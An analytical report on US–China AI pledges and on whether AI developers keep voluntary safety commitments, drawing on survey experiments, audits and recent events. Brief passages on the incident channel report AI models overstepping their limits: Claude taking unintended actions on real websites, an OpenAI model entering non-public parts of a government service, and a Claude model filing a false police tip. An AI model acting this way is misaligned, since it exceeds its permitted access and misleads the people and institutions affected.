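A promise that no court enforces might still bind a government if its own citizens object when it breaks it. Tingley and Tomz (2022), in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, tested this with four survey experiments on American adults. In the first, in autumn 2018, 2,884 people read about a future in which the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut its carbon emissions by 25%. The story varied at random in what the government then did and in whether it reported that "many countries said the US should be ashamed of itself".

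| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25%, as promised | 73% | 70% |

Criticism made a large difference only when the government had kept part of its promise. People disliked a government that did nothing even without criticism, and most still supported a criticized government if it had done what it said. Without criticism, a government that made a fifth of the promised cut gained most of the available support, and making the full cut added only nine points. If other countries criticized the government only when it fell short, full compliance earned about 30 points more than partial compliance.

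Governments can reduce some of this damage by how they respond. Among 1,160 other people who read that the government had apologized and promised to do more, the loss for a government that had partly complied was 8 points instead of 22. Among the 1,214 who read that it had told foreigners to stop meddling, the loss was 16 points. *Strategies of Contestation*, a survey experiment on breaches of rules about torture, trade and chemical weapons, likewise found that governments can soften the backlash, although their supporters' views limit which responses they can use.

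The last experiment, with 2,878 people in January 2021, found that complaints from countries that were not American allies did about as much harm as complaints from allies. Chinese criticism of American conduct on AI might therefore have some effect, but the respondents read about complaints from "many countries", not from a single rival with an obvious interest in the matter.

All of these people read that the United States had made the promise, so their answers can't show how much of the disapproval was about a broken promise and how much about weak climate policy. *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (2019), an earlier study by the same two researchers, varied whether the country had joined. Support for emissions controls was much higher when it had, even though the commitments were purely voluntary.

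Chaudoin (2012) found a narrower effect in an experiment on trade. People who already favoured or opposed free trade reacted little when they learned that their leader had broken an agreement, and only those without an opinion minded. Few voters probably have a settled view on how rival powers should report AI incidents to each other, so a breach, if they heard about it, might bother more of them than Chaudoin's result first suggests.

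Voters would probably not hear about a secret breach. The surveys told every respondent exactly what the government had done, but a secret breach draws no criticism and does not change approval until somebody leaks it. Even then, a government accused of breaking Bessent's version of the Shenzhen understanding could reply that an officer had been "involved", and voters would have no figures such as 5% or 25% to compare.

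The effect on China is even more doubtful. Tingley and Tomz leave open whether criticism could push an autocratic government to keep its climate promises. Chinese leaders care about prestige and public anger, but they have no election to lose and they control much of what citizens read about a breach. Foreign criticism can also provoke defiance. According to a researcher's essay in Public Seminar, when Senator Ted Cruz proposed in 2014 to rename the street outside the Chinese embassy in Washington after the dissident Liu Xiaobo, some people in China urged their government to rename the American embassy's address "Snowden Street".

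If nonbinding promises get their force from voters, the US–China promises constrain the United States more than China. A known breach would do more political damage to an American president than to Xi, so the United States has a reason to want verification and China has a reason to be comfortable without it.

### What policy elites fear

In *No False Promises*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor (2017) studied people much closer to the real decision. Their 95 American participants, who had an average of 22 years' experience, included former members of Congress, senior trade and Treasury officials, business executives and interest group staff. All read about a proposed trade treaty. A random half were told that it had an independent mechanism that "promptly and credibly punishes" any country that breaks the rules, and the rest were told that it had no formal way to punish violators.

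The participants first estimated how likely they were to sign, in one of five bands. Then they learned there was a 50% chance their own country would fail to comply, and answered again. The vast majority put their chance of signing above 60% the first time and below 60% the second, and the average fell by about 15 percentage points. The fall was only about three points larger with the penalty than without it.

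One reading is that officials expect a broken promise to hurt their country's reputation even when the agreement includes no punishment. The design leaves this uncertain, because the researchers reminded everyone that a breach could damage the country's credibility, and a formal penalty may have seemed a minor addition. Everyone also received the warning about compliance, so only the penalty was randomized. With fewer than 50 people in each group, the comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

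The result fits the argument by Downs and his colleagues that governments rarely make promises they expect to break. Some of this caution might remain even when a breach would go undiscovered. Officials who worry about reputation would have less reason to refuse, but those who dislike making false promises would have as much reason as before. The experiment doesn't show how common each type is. The mechanism doesn't depend on elections, since it works through the people who decide whether to sign. But all 95 participants were American, and Chinese officials might weigh the same risks differently. More patient participants were more deterred by the risk of a breach, though the researchers treat this correlation as tentative.

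### Testing legal force

Both versions of the agreement in *No False Promises* were treaties, so the experiment varied punishment but not legal force. The Paris experiments didn't vary legal force either. A direct test would tell half the respondents that the United States and China had signed a treaty requiring them to report AI incidents, and the other half that the two presidents had issued a joint statement with identical terms. Everyone would then read that the American government had concealed an incident. If approval fell equally in both halves, legal force would have made no difference to voters.

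*Preferences and Compliance with International Law* (2021) gives some reason to expect a small difference, because it argues that norms without legal force, such as UN recommendations, can also shift public opinion and lead voters to expect certain policies. The difference might be larger among officials and their lawyers.

### Surveys and crisis exercises on AI

Recent surveys on AI show what the public wants, which is only a first step towards punishing a government for breaking an agreement. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, including just over 2,000 each in China and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical regulations, which were randomly varied to favour safety or innovation, government or company control, and national or international rules.

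Across the seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it favoured safety. Americans clearly shared this preference. Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). International rules were more popular than national ones overall, especially for warfare, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. In both China and the United States, then, a leader might gain more support by making AI safer at home than by keeping a promise to the other country. This is an inference, because the proposals did not include a pledge between rivals or a breach of one.

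Voters might not object if their government breaks a promise on military AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country survey, asked Americans how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, including identifying possible targets for air strikes. The average answer was 4.88 on a scale from 1 to 7, mildly in favour.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the most direct recent treatment of secret cheating, mathematically models a pause in advanced AI development between the United States and China. Under its assumptions, both countries gain from the pause, but each still has an incentive to advance secretly, so the agreement depends on whether the other side can find out and restart its own programme in time. The model puts the critical window for responding at 6.89 months, but the decimals deserve little weight because they depend on assumed payoffs. The importance of timely detection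 fits the laboratory results, where cooperation depended on players seeing early what the others had done.

Crisis exercises put experienced people in a more realistic situation, but they usually run one scenario with one group, so there is nothing to compare the outcome with. In July 2026 members of Congress and their staff worked through a simulated Taiwan crisis that included Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a scenario that would be harder for any incident channel to handle. Players received ambiguous intelligence that an American laboratory might have lost control of a system, along with signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese breakthrough.

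The exercises do help identify what an AI pledge would need to contain. In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, participants who had no agreed threshold for a national crisis spent their time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had to consider whether to share threat information with potential adversaries. The September 2026 agreement leaves "incident" undefined, so American and Chinese officials could lose time in the same way. Organizers could test the channel by running one scenario many times and giving a randomly chosen half of the teams a line to the other side. This would be a better way to study secret breaches than the surveys, because the teams would have to decide what to disclose.

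### Small stakes and stand-ins

Students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment could earn at most €38.50. Someone who gives up a few euros to keep a promise may behave differently from a government that believes AI could decide a war. Larger stakes would probably make cheating more tempting, but the experiment also lacked some reasons to cooperate. The students played for money only once and were identified by the letters A to E, whereas the US and Chinese governments will still have to deal with each other after any breach.

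The surveys measure what people say a few minutes after reading a story. Respondents lose nothing by disapproving. Tingley and Tomz describe their results as the potential effect of criticism on people who learn of it, but a real voter might never notice the criticism, or might care more about prices. Their main figures include only respondents who answered at least 80% of the comprehension questions correctly, though the conclusions were similar with everyone included.

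The policy elites most resemble the people who make these decisions. But they answered questions about trade individually, whereas an American promise on AI would depend on the Treasury, the Pentagon and several other agencies, which may disagree about whether to keep it.

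## What the two governments did after their AI pledges

The two governments' conduct since making their pledges is more direct evidence than any experiment, but there is little of it so far. By 5 December 2026, the Lima statement on nuclear weapons was two years old, the plan for an incident channel was ten weeks old, and the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions was sixteen days old.

### Nuclear weapons before and after Lima

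The United States had a written policy on human control two years before Lima. The Pentagon promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep humans involved in both informing and carrying out a nuclear decision. American diplomats later cut this broad promise from their declaration on military AI. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then in charge of American nuclear forces, said he wanted AI to speed up the analysis that reaches commanders, but that a person must always make the decision.

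Congress put a similar principle into law five weeks after Lima. The annual defence act that Biden signed on 23 December 2024 declares, as a matter of policy, that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. Lima is unlikely to have caused this, because Congress had been working on the act since the spring. Members of both parties had also introduced a stricter bill in April 2023, which would have banned federal spending on any launch by an AI system without meaningful human control. That bill never passed, and the provision Congress enacted uses the word "should" and sets no penalty for violations.

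China had made no comparable public promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, said the United States would welcome the same commitment from China and Russia that it had already made with Britain and France. In September China declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint on military AI, which included a passage on human control of nuclear weapons. In November Xi and Biden both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them.

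MacCarthy and Schonander claim that both governments already held the policy and negotiated only when to announce it. This is well supported for the United States. The claim about China is an inference, though probably a correct one. Nothing suggests that China ever planned to let a computer launch its missiles, and the party leadership has always kept tight control of them. But China was unwilling to state this policy in May or September and willing in November, so the talks may have changed what it would commit to in public. It may instead have disliked the Seoul text for other reasons and preferred to make the promise directly to the United States.

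The wording is also evidence against the claim. If the Americans had been free to announce their existing policy, they would presumably have used the broad 2022 version, not one limited to the decision itself. The two governments seem to have settled on the part both could accept, which would mean they negotiated some of the substance too.

In late 2025 both governments had a chance to repeat the promise at the UN General Assembly, where a resolution asked nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that nuclear command systems using AI would stay under human control. More than 110 countries voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, and China seems to have abstained. A vote against the resolution doesn't contradict Lima, because the resolution covered the whole command system and called for published policies. But a government that wanted to strengthen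 the Lima promise could have supported the resolution or proposed a narrower one.

The joint statement could still have an effect, because stating a policy jointly can make it harder to abandon later. A Chinese general who proposed an automated launch system in 2030 would be asking Xi to contradict his own published statement. An American general would already have to overcome the promise to Britain and France and the 2024 act, so the Lima statement adds less in Washington than in Beijing. A joint statement may also reassure each side that it doesn't need to automate to keep up with the other.

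This reply is weak because nobody outside a command post would be likely to see the departure from the pledge. The 1998 promise on missile targets had the same problem. Any penalty for breaking the pledge would have to come mostly from insiders, such as officers who know what their president promised and object to a plan that breaks it. That is plausible, but there is no public evidence that it has happened in either country.

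The pressure to automate could grow. The Pentagon's annual reports on Chinese military power describe China building the satellites and radars it would need to launch its missiles on warning, before incoming ones land. Its leaders would then have only minutes to decide, which would make it more attractive to use AI to sort the warning data, as the Lima sentence allows.

Without the Lima statement, people would almost certainly still control the decision to use nuclear weapons in both countries in December 2026, so the statement has probably had almost no effect so far. It has also done no visible harm and required almost nothing of either government. It may matter more if one side is seriously tempted to hand the decision to AI. Even then, its effect will be hard to isolate because the two governments keep making other promises. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced agreements on nuclear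 risks after they met in China on 19 November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026).

### Why the Geneva channel ended

The first AI dialogue had only one meeting, in Geneva in May 2024. After Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, visited Beijing that August, China mentioned a second round "at an appropriate time" in its account of the talks, but that round never took place.

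The channel was already idle when Trump's team abandoned it. The Biden administration had failed to arrange another round in the eight months after Geneva, with the same officials who had arranged the first. The Asia Society blames generalist staffing for the channel's end, and others blame the new administration's lack of interest, but both explanations date its decline too late.

A simpler explanation is that the dispute over chip controls had left neither government with much reason to resume the talks quickly. Neither government broke a promise by letting them lapse. Biden and Xi had agreed in 2023 that their experts should talk, and the experts did, but the two leaders had not committed to a series of meetings.

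The talks resumed in 2026, after Anthropic announced on 7 April that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and that it would not release the model to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement the turning point for restarting the dialogue. Anthropic gave selected organizations access so they could repair their systems, but none was Chinese, and its chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chow reports that concern about AI rose in both Washington and Beijing after Mythos. About five weeks after the announcement, Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks.

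Four months after agreeing in May to hold talks on AI, the two governments held them in New York. They would probably have talked about AI at some point in 2026 even without the agreement, since both had a new reason to, but the agreement may have brought the talks forward and given officials a mandate to prepare them.

### Did the November round take place?

In September the two governments promised another exchange no later than November. Within days, both indicated that they did not want the dialogue to set rules for other countries. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The Chinese foreign ministry, asked whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, said that the UN should be the main channel, according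 to Beijing Review.

On 10 November Bessent said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later the governments had still not announced a separate date for the next round. China's public summary of the September agreement listed none of the subjects Bessent expected to cover, such as testing models before release. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met on 19 November, but by 5 December there was no public account of a separate session of the dialogue.

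Whether they kept the promise depends on what counts as an "exchange". A conversation between the presidents might qualify. According to BigGo Finance, Trump told NBC, "We talked about SI", and said both men thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails", though "we didn't get into the definition" of minimum. But both versions of the September text mention the next exchange right after naming the dialogue, so the more natural reading is a session between officials. If so, there is no public evidence that the two sides kept the promise.

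The two governments may have met privately about AI. Bessent was in Shenzhen, and officials often hold unannounced talks on the sidelines of a summit. But the two governments tend to publicize meetings that produce something. The trade council they created in May first met on 13 November, and reports soon valued the goods under discussion at about $30 billion on each side. The silence about AI suggests either that no session took place or that one did but produced nothing either side wanted to announce.

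Outsiders still can't say whether the governments kept this promise, even though it named a forum and a month and was the easiest of all the AI promises to check. That is more worrying than a delay of a few weeks, which would hardly matter. Officials could hold the session at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where AsiaOne reports the presidents are due to meet again.

### The incident channel

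The two governments had apparently not finished setting up the incident channel by mid-November. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two countries "are establishing" it, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. No later statement shows that it has opened. By 17 November the governments had published nothing to fill the gaps in the September texts, according to EconoTimes.

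The Cold War hotline took only ten weeks to set up, a short time in diplomacy. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the agreement on 20 June 1963, and a teleprinter circuit across the Atlantic was working by 30 August. Connecting two offices is much easier now, but the AI channel is harder to set up because officials have to agree on what to use it for, whereas in 1963 everyone knew roughly what a nuclear emergency was.

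Several incidents became public in the weeks after the agreement. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work, including some sites that belonged to US government agencies. OpenAI has said that during an internal exercise in June, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

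No public evidence shows that Washington used the channel to tell Beijing about any of these cases. Not doing so would not have been a breach, because the September texts contain no duty to report and the companies' disclosures did not describe harm to Chinese systems. Beijing could also read those public disclosures itself. The channel would be most useful in cases that a company or an army wanted to keep quiet.

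Bessent expects prompt warnings, but a government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received from the developer, as one of the October cases shows. In July, a Claude model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). Even a perfectly run channel would have been two months late in this case, unless officials had found the problem themselves.

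Cyberattacks would be a more obvious use for the channel. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that "dangerous" Chinese AI models were being used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reports. American officials may have raised specific attacks with Beijing in private, but we can't tell from the public accusation whether they did. They could have done so without the September pledge, through embassies or other lines of communication. If the channel ever has an effect, it will be to get such a message through faster or to someone who understands it. Judging whether it does will require either a known emergency or an official willing to describe a call.

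### Military programmes after Shenzhen

On 30 November, eleven days after Trump and Xi discussed keeping humans involved in military decisions, an internal Pentagon memo set deadlines for an Autonomous Warfare Command. The command is meant to unite the armed forces' drone efforts and begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

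Creating this command would not breach the Shenzhen understanding in any of Bessent's three versions, though the timing looks bad. All three concern how a military uses AI, and none limits which weapons it may buy or how it organizes the people who operate them. The Pentagon had also been moving in this direction since at least 2023, when it announced a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, mainly with China in mind. Its AI strategy of January 2026 included projects on drone swarms and on AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

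China has similar ambitions. Its armed forces have written for years about "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI speeds up both decisions and weapons. In September 2025, they showed uncrewed aircraft and submarines at a parade in Beijing. Displaying or building such weapons would not breach the understanding either, even if China had published it.

The table applies Bessent's three versions to activities that either military might undertake. The answers are judgements, because he left the main terms undefined.

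| Activity | Humans involved in "any military decisions" | AI not "autonomous for major military actions" | No major operation "launched without a human being involved" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a command for autonomous weapons | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| Buying and testing drone swarms | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| A large swarm attack that an officer orders, in which software picks the targets | Probably a breach | Possibly a breach | No breach |
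| An AI system that answers a cyberattack by shutting down a foreign power grid, without asking anyone | Breach | Breach, if the action is "major" | Breach, if it counts as a major military operation |

Outsiders might notice the swarm attack but would struggle to prove who or what had chosen the targets. They could easily mistake the attack on the power grid for one that a person had ordered, and the government responsible would have good reason not to correct them.

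Existing American policy roughly shows what the United States would have done without the understanding. A Pentagon directive of January 2023 requires that autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each target. The directive is compatible with the weakest of Bessent's versions, so on that reading the United States promised what it was already doing. The strongest version would be stricter, and if the Pentagon rewrote the directive to require human involvement in every decision, that would be the clearest public sign that Shenzhen had changed something. China has published nothing as detailed, so an equivalent change there would be much harder to see.

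Sixteen days is far too short to expect either, because armed forces take months to revise a directive and years to change a weapon. A system that a contractor was already building on 18 November would look the same in December whether or not the two presidents had spoken.

### Chip restrictions and export controls

The two governments have kept restricting each other's access to AI technology while making safety pledges. On 2 December 2024, sixteen days after the Lima meeting, the Biden administration announced new controls on advanced memory chips and chipmaking equipment and added about 140 companies to a trade blacklist. The next day, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and other manufacturers need.

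On 16 November 2026, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department again tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power instead of buying chips. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for it.

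The United States had also just signed an agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. Asked on 16 November whether the agreement would affect the summit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson objected to "closed and exclusive" circles in AI but said the two sides were still in touch about the meeting, China News Service reported.

China had proposed restrictions of its own on 16 October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a draft list of 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. The draft exempts technology that is already public. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according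 to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

None of these measures breaches a safety pledge. The two governments have promised to hold talks, open a channel and keep humans in control of certain decisions. Neither has promised the other chips, models or fair treatment in trade, and the American negotiators kept chip controls out of the AI talks in September. Bessent also separated safety from competition after Shenzhen, saying that human involvement in major operations had "nothing to do with competition".

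Competition still affects what the pledges can achieve. A government that is already losing access to chips has less to lose if the safety talks collapse. China nevertheless went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting three days after the new restrictions, which suggests that it either valued the wider relationship enough to tolerate them or had expected them. Unlike in 2024, the two governments have so far discussed safety while quarreling over chips, perhaps because the safety pledges require so little.

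Some controls could also serve a safety purpose. The two countries have not published the protocol on non-state actors that Bessent promised in May, but both have since taken steps that partly fit its aim. Under June's voluntary US scheme, developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release so that it can test the models' hacking abilities in secret. On 12 June the US government also restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The Asia Society attributes this to fears that foreign adversaries and non-state actors would get around the models' safeguards. By mid-July the government had lifted the restriction on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. China's commerce ministry listed preventing misuse as one aim of its October draft.

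Each government had enough reasons of its own to take these steps, and would probably have done much the same without the May conversation or Bessent's mention of a protocol. Mythos had alarmed American officials a month before the Beijing summit, and the June restriction treated Chinese users as part of the problem. China's draft would help it keep valuable technology in the country, but criminals could still download models that are already public, because the draft exempts them.

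## Whether AI developers keep voluntary commitments

Since 2023, leading AI developers have made their own public safety promises, usually because a government asked. Several outside groups have audited the results. Their audits contain far more data than the short record of the US–China pledges, but most grade documents because outsiders see little of what developers do internally.

### The promises made at Seoul

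On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose ones. The signatories included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and one Chinese developer, Zhipu (now Z.ai). Four more companies joined later.

Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, explaining how it would identify and limit severe risks. Each framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and say what the company would do if a model reached one. If safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

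That promise demands much more than anything the United States and China have promised each other, since a company could have to give up its most valuable product to keep it. But companies can easily weaken the promise, because each chooses its own thresholds and the text lets them change their approach later if they publish their reasons.

The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, tracks which signatories have published safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 of the 20 in December. METR had also counted 12 in March, a few weeks after the deadline, so at most 12 companies published on time. Six had published nothing, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was for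 AI that runs on devices.

Some of the 12 companies kept only part of the promise; xAI's first framework, for example, was a draft. In February 2025, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, judged that most of the original signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not fully kept the promise, according to the press release *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025).

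METR's tables support the same conclusion. Nine of the 12 frameworks set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a model's release, and eight give conditions for halting its development. Only six do all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. By this stricter test, 30% of the signatories had published frameworks that met the central promise by the end of 2025.

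Little had changed by June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) finished collecting evidence on nine large developers, seven of which had signed at Seoul. Mistral and Z.ai still had not published a framework 16 months after the deadline.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the risk-management nonprofit SaferAI, scored each of the 12 frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that copied the best passage on each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%, so the low scores don't simply reflect an impossible standard.

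These scores measure how much a company promises and how precisely, not whether it keeps its promises, so a company could do everything in its framework and still score 10%. "We may consider" earns less than "we will", and a framework full of such tentative wording is almost impossible to break. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity.

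A high score doesn't prove good conduct either. xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its safety evaluations, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report those results. The February draft of the framework also included specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published in August, left them out. By then, Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking.

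Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement and publish a reason for every score. They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. G42's rank therefore deserves less weight than the others.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google has faced the best-known accusation of breaking the Seoul commitments. On 25 March 2025 it let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, under the label "experimental". It published a short model card about three weeks later and fuller safety results at the end of April. In August about 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that the model had gone through safety checks, including testing by Britain's AI Security Institute.

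The Seoul text doesn't make clear whether Google broke its commitments. Companies promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and Google may well have done so. They also promised to report publicly on the model's capabilities and limitations, but the text sets no deadline, so Google could publish a month after release without clearly breaking a rule. Still, a safety report is most useful before millions of people have access to a model, and labeling this one experimental didn't limit their access.

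The case also shows that a small omission in a text can prevent anyone from proving a breach. If the signatories had promised to publish a report "on or before the day of public release", there would have been little to argue about.

### Sixteen companies and eight promises to the White House

The closest thing to a measured compliance rate comes from a study of earlier promises to the White House. In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 companies to accept eight voluntary commitments on AI, and Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) splits these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. Two researchers independently answered each question for each company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024.

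The average score was 53%. OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple satisfied only four (13%). Results differed even more between promises:

| Promise | Result | Who could check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 of 16 companies | Anyone |
| Mark AI-made images and audio | 84% on average, among the eight companies that make them | Anyone with the right tools |
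| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% on average | Anyone, since the programme has to be public |
| Protect the model's weights from theft | 17% on average | Mostly insiders |
| Share safety information with the government | 2 of 16 companies | The company and the government |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 of 16 companies | Anyone |

Companies did best on commitments that also helped them sell their products. Developers want to advertise what their models can do, and Wang and colleagues note that the market rewards this even without a commitment.

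Companies did not always keep promises that outsiders could check. Half of them scored zero on the promise to reward people for finding flaws, even though such a programme is hard to keep secret. Easy checking may make companies more likely to keep a promise, but it doesn't make them willing to pay people to expose their mistakes.

The low score for protecting model weights is harder to interpret. The companies promised to protect the weights but not to publish how, and publishing the details could help thieves. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, but the method can't distinguish a company that has no protections from one that doesn't disclose them. The paper also gives a second average for this promise, 22.9%, which can't be right. Only five companies scored above zero and none scored above 67%, so the average could not exceed 21%.

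Other features of the method probably push the scores up. The wider commitment on marking AI-made content averaged 92% across all 16 companies because those that make no images or audio got full marks. The researchers also looked for actions since the beginning of 2023, at least six months before any company signed, so a company could get credit for something it was already doing. They first agreed on only 76% of the scores and settled the rest by discussion. They disagreed mostly because the promises were vague. For example, it is unclear exactly when a company has "empowered" its trust and safety team.

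The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% on published compliance, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. The extra two months can't explain much of that difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's business better, which is the selection problem again. The study doesn't compare signatories with companies that didn't sign or estimate what signatories would have done otherwise, so it provides almost no evidence about the commitments' effect.

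### Hiroshima reports and China's own commitments

The G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, through talks known as the Hiroshima process. Companies do not sign the code as they signed the commitments at Seoul. Instead, since February 2025, they can answer a long questionnaire about how they manage risk, test models and handle incidents. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers in full.

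Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had filed substantive reports by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Meta, xAI and Mistral, which are also based in G7 countries, had not, but they broke no commitment because they never promised to file. The reports make companies easier to compare, but the companies write the answers themselves, so a report is better evidence of openness than of safe conduct.

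In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that some of the language is identical to the Seoul text. The companies promised to test their models for severe threats, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to set up internal safety organizations. They also promised to secure their data and infrastructure and to take suitable precautions with open-source models, which the Seoul text doesn't mention.

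The largest difference is that the Chinese commitments do not focus on red lines or on what a company must do after crossing one, so they are weaker on the point that matters most for a dangerous model. Singer suggests that the Chinese government wanted to show that it would not overregulate AI.

Little is known about whether the companies have complied. There is no public audit comparable to the White House study, and the Future of Life Institute's index covers only a few of the signatories and doesn't score these commitments. The index does report that DeepSeek publishes neither its models' standing instructions nor a detailed account of how they should behave. That is a poor record on transparency in general, but the Chinese text may not require either document.

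Although voluntary, these commitments carry some official weight. The industry alliance behind them takes guidance from China's industry ministry, and a think tank under the same ministry announced them. Pledges that the alliance helped draft in 2019 and 2020 later formed the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company might reasonably treat such a pledge as an early draft of the law, which would give it a reason to comply that most American signatories lack.

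### Did the pledges change anything?

Three of the 12 published frameworks predate the Seoul pledge. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind released its framework four days before the summit, perhaps with it in mind. The pledge can therefore have prompted at most nine of the 12.

The Paris deadline probably prompted some developers to publish their safety frameworks. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published within about a week of it, and METR's count of developers with published frameworks then stayed at 12 for the rest of the year. Customer demand for safe products and concerns about liability may explain why the companies were willing to publish at all, but they would not explain why four did so around the same date. New laws fit the timing less well. The EU's duties for makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025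 and California passed its law the following month, but neither led METR to add a developer to its list. The laws seem to have had more influence on later revisions, since the Future of Life Institute found that developers published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

The pledge very likely changed when some companies published, and possibly whether they published at all. It's much less clear that the pledge changed how they build or release models.

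The nine developers the institute covers include both companies that signed and companies that didn't, so the two groups can be compared. Seven experts graded them in six areas, and the scores below are on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

| Company | Signed at Seoul | Published a framework | Hiroshima report | EU code of practice | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signed | 2.66 |
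| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signed | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signed | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Declined | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | Not in a G7 country | No public position | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | Not in a G7 country | No public position | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | Signed one chapter | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | Not in a G7 country | No public position | 0.47 |
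| Mistral | Yes | No | No | Signed | 0.33 |

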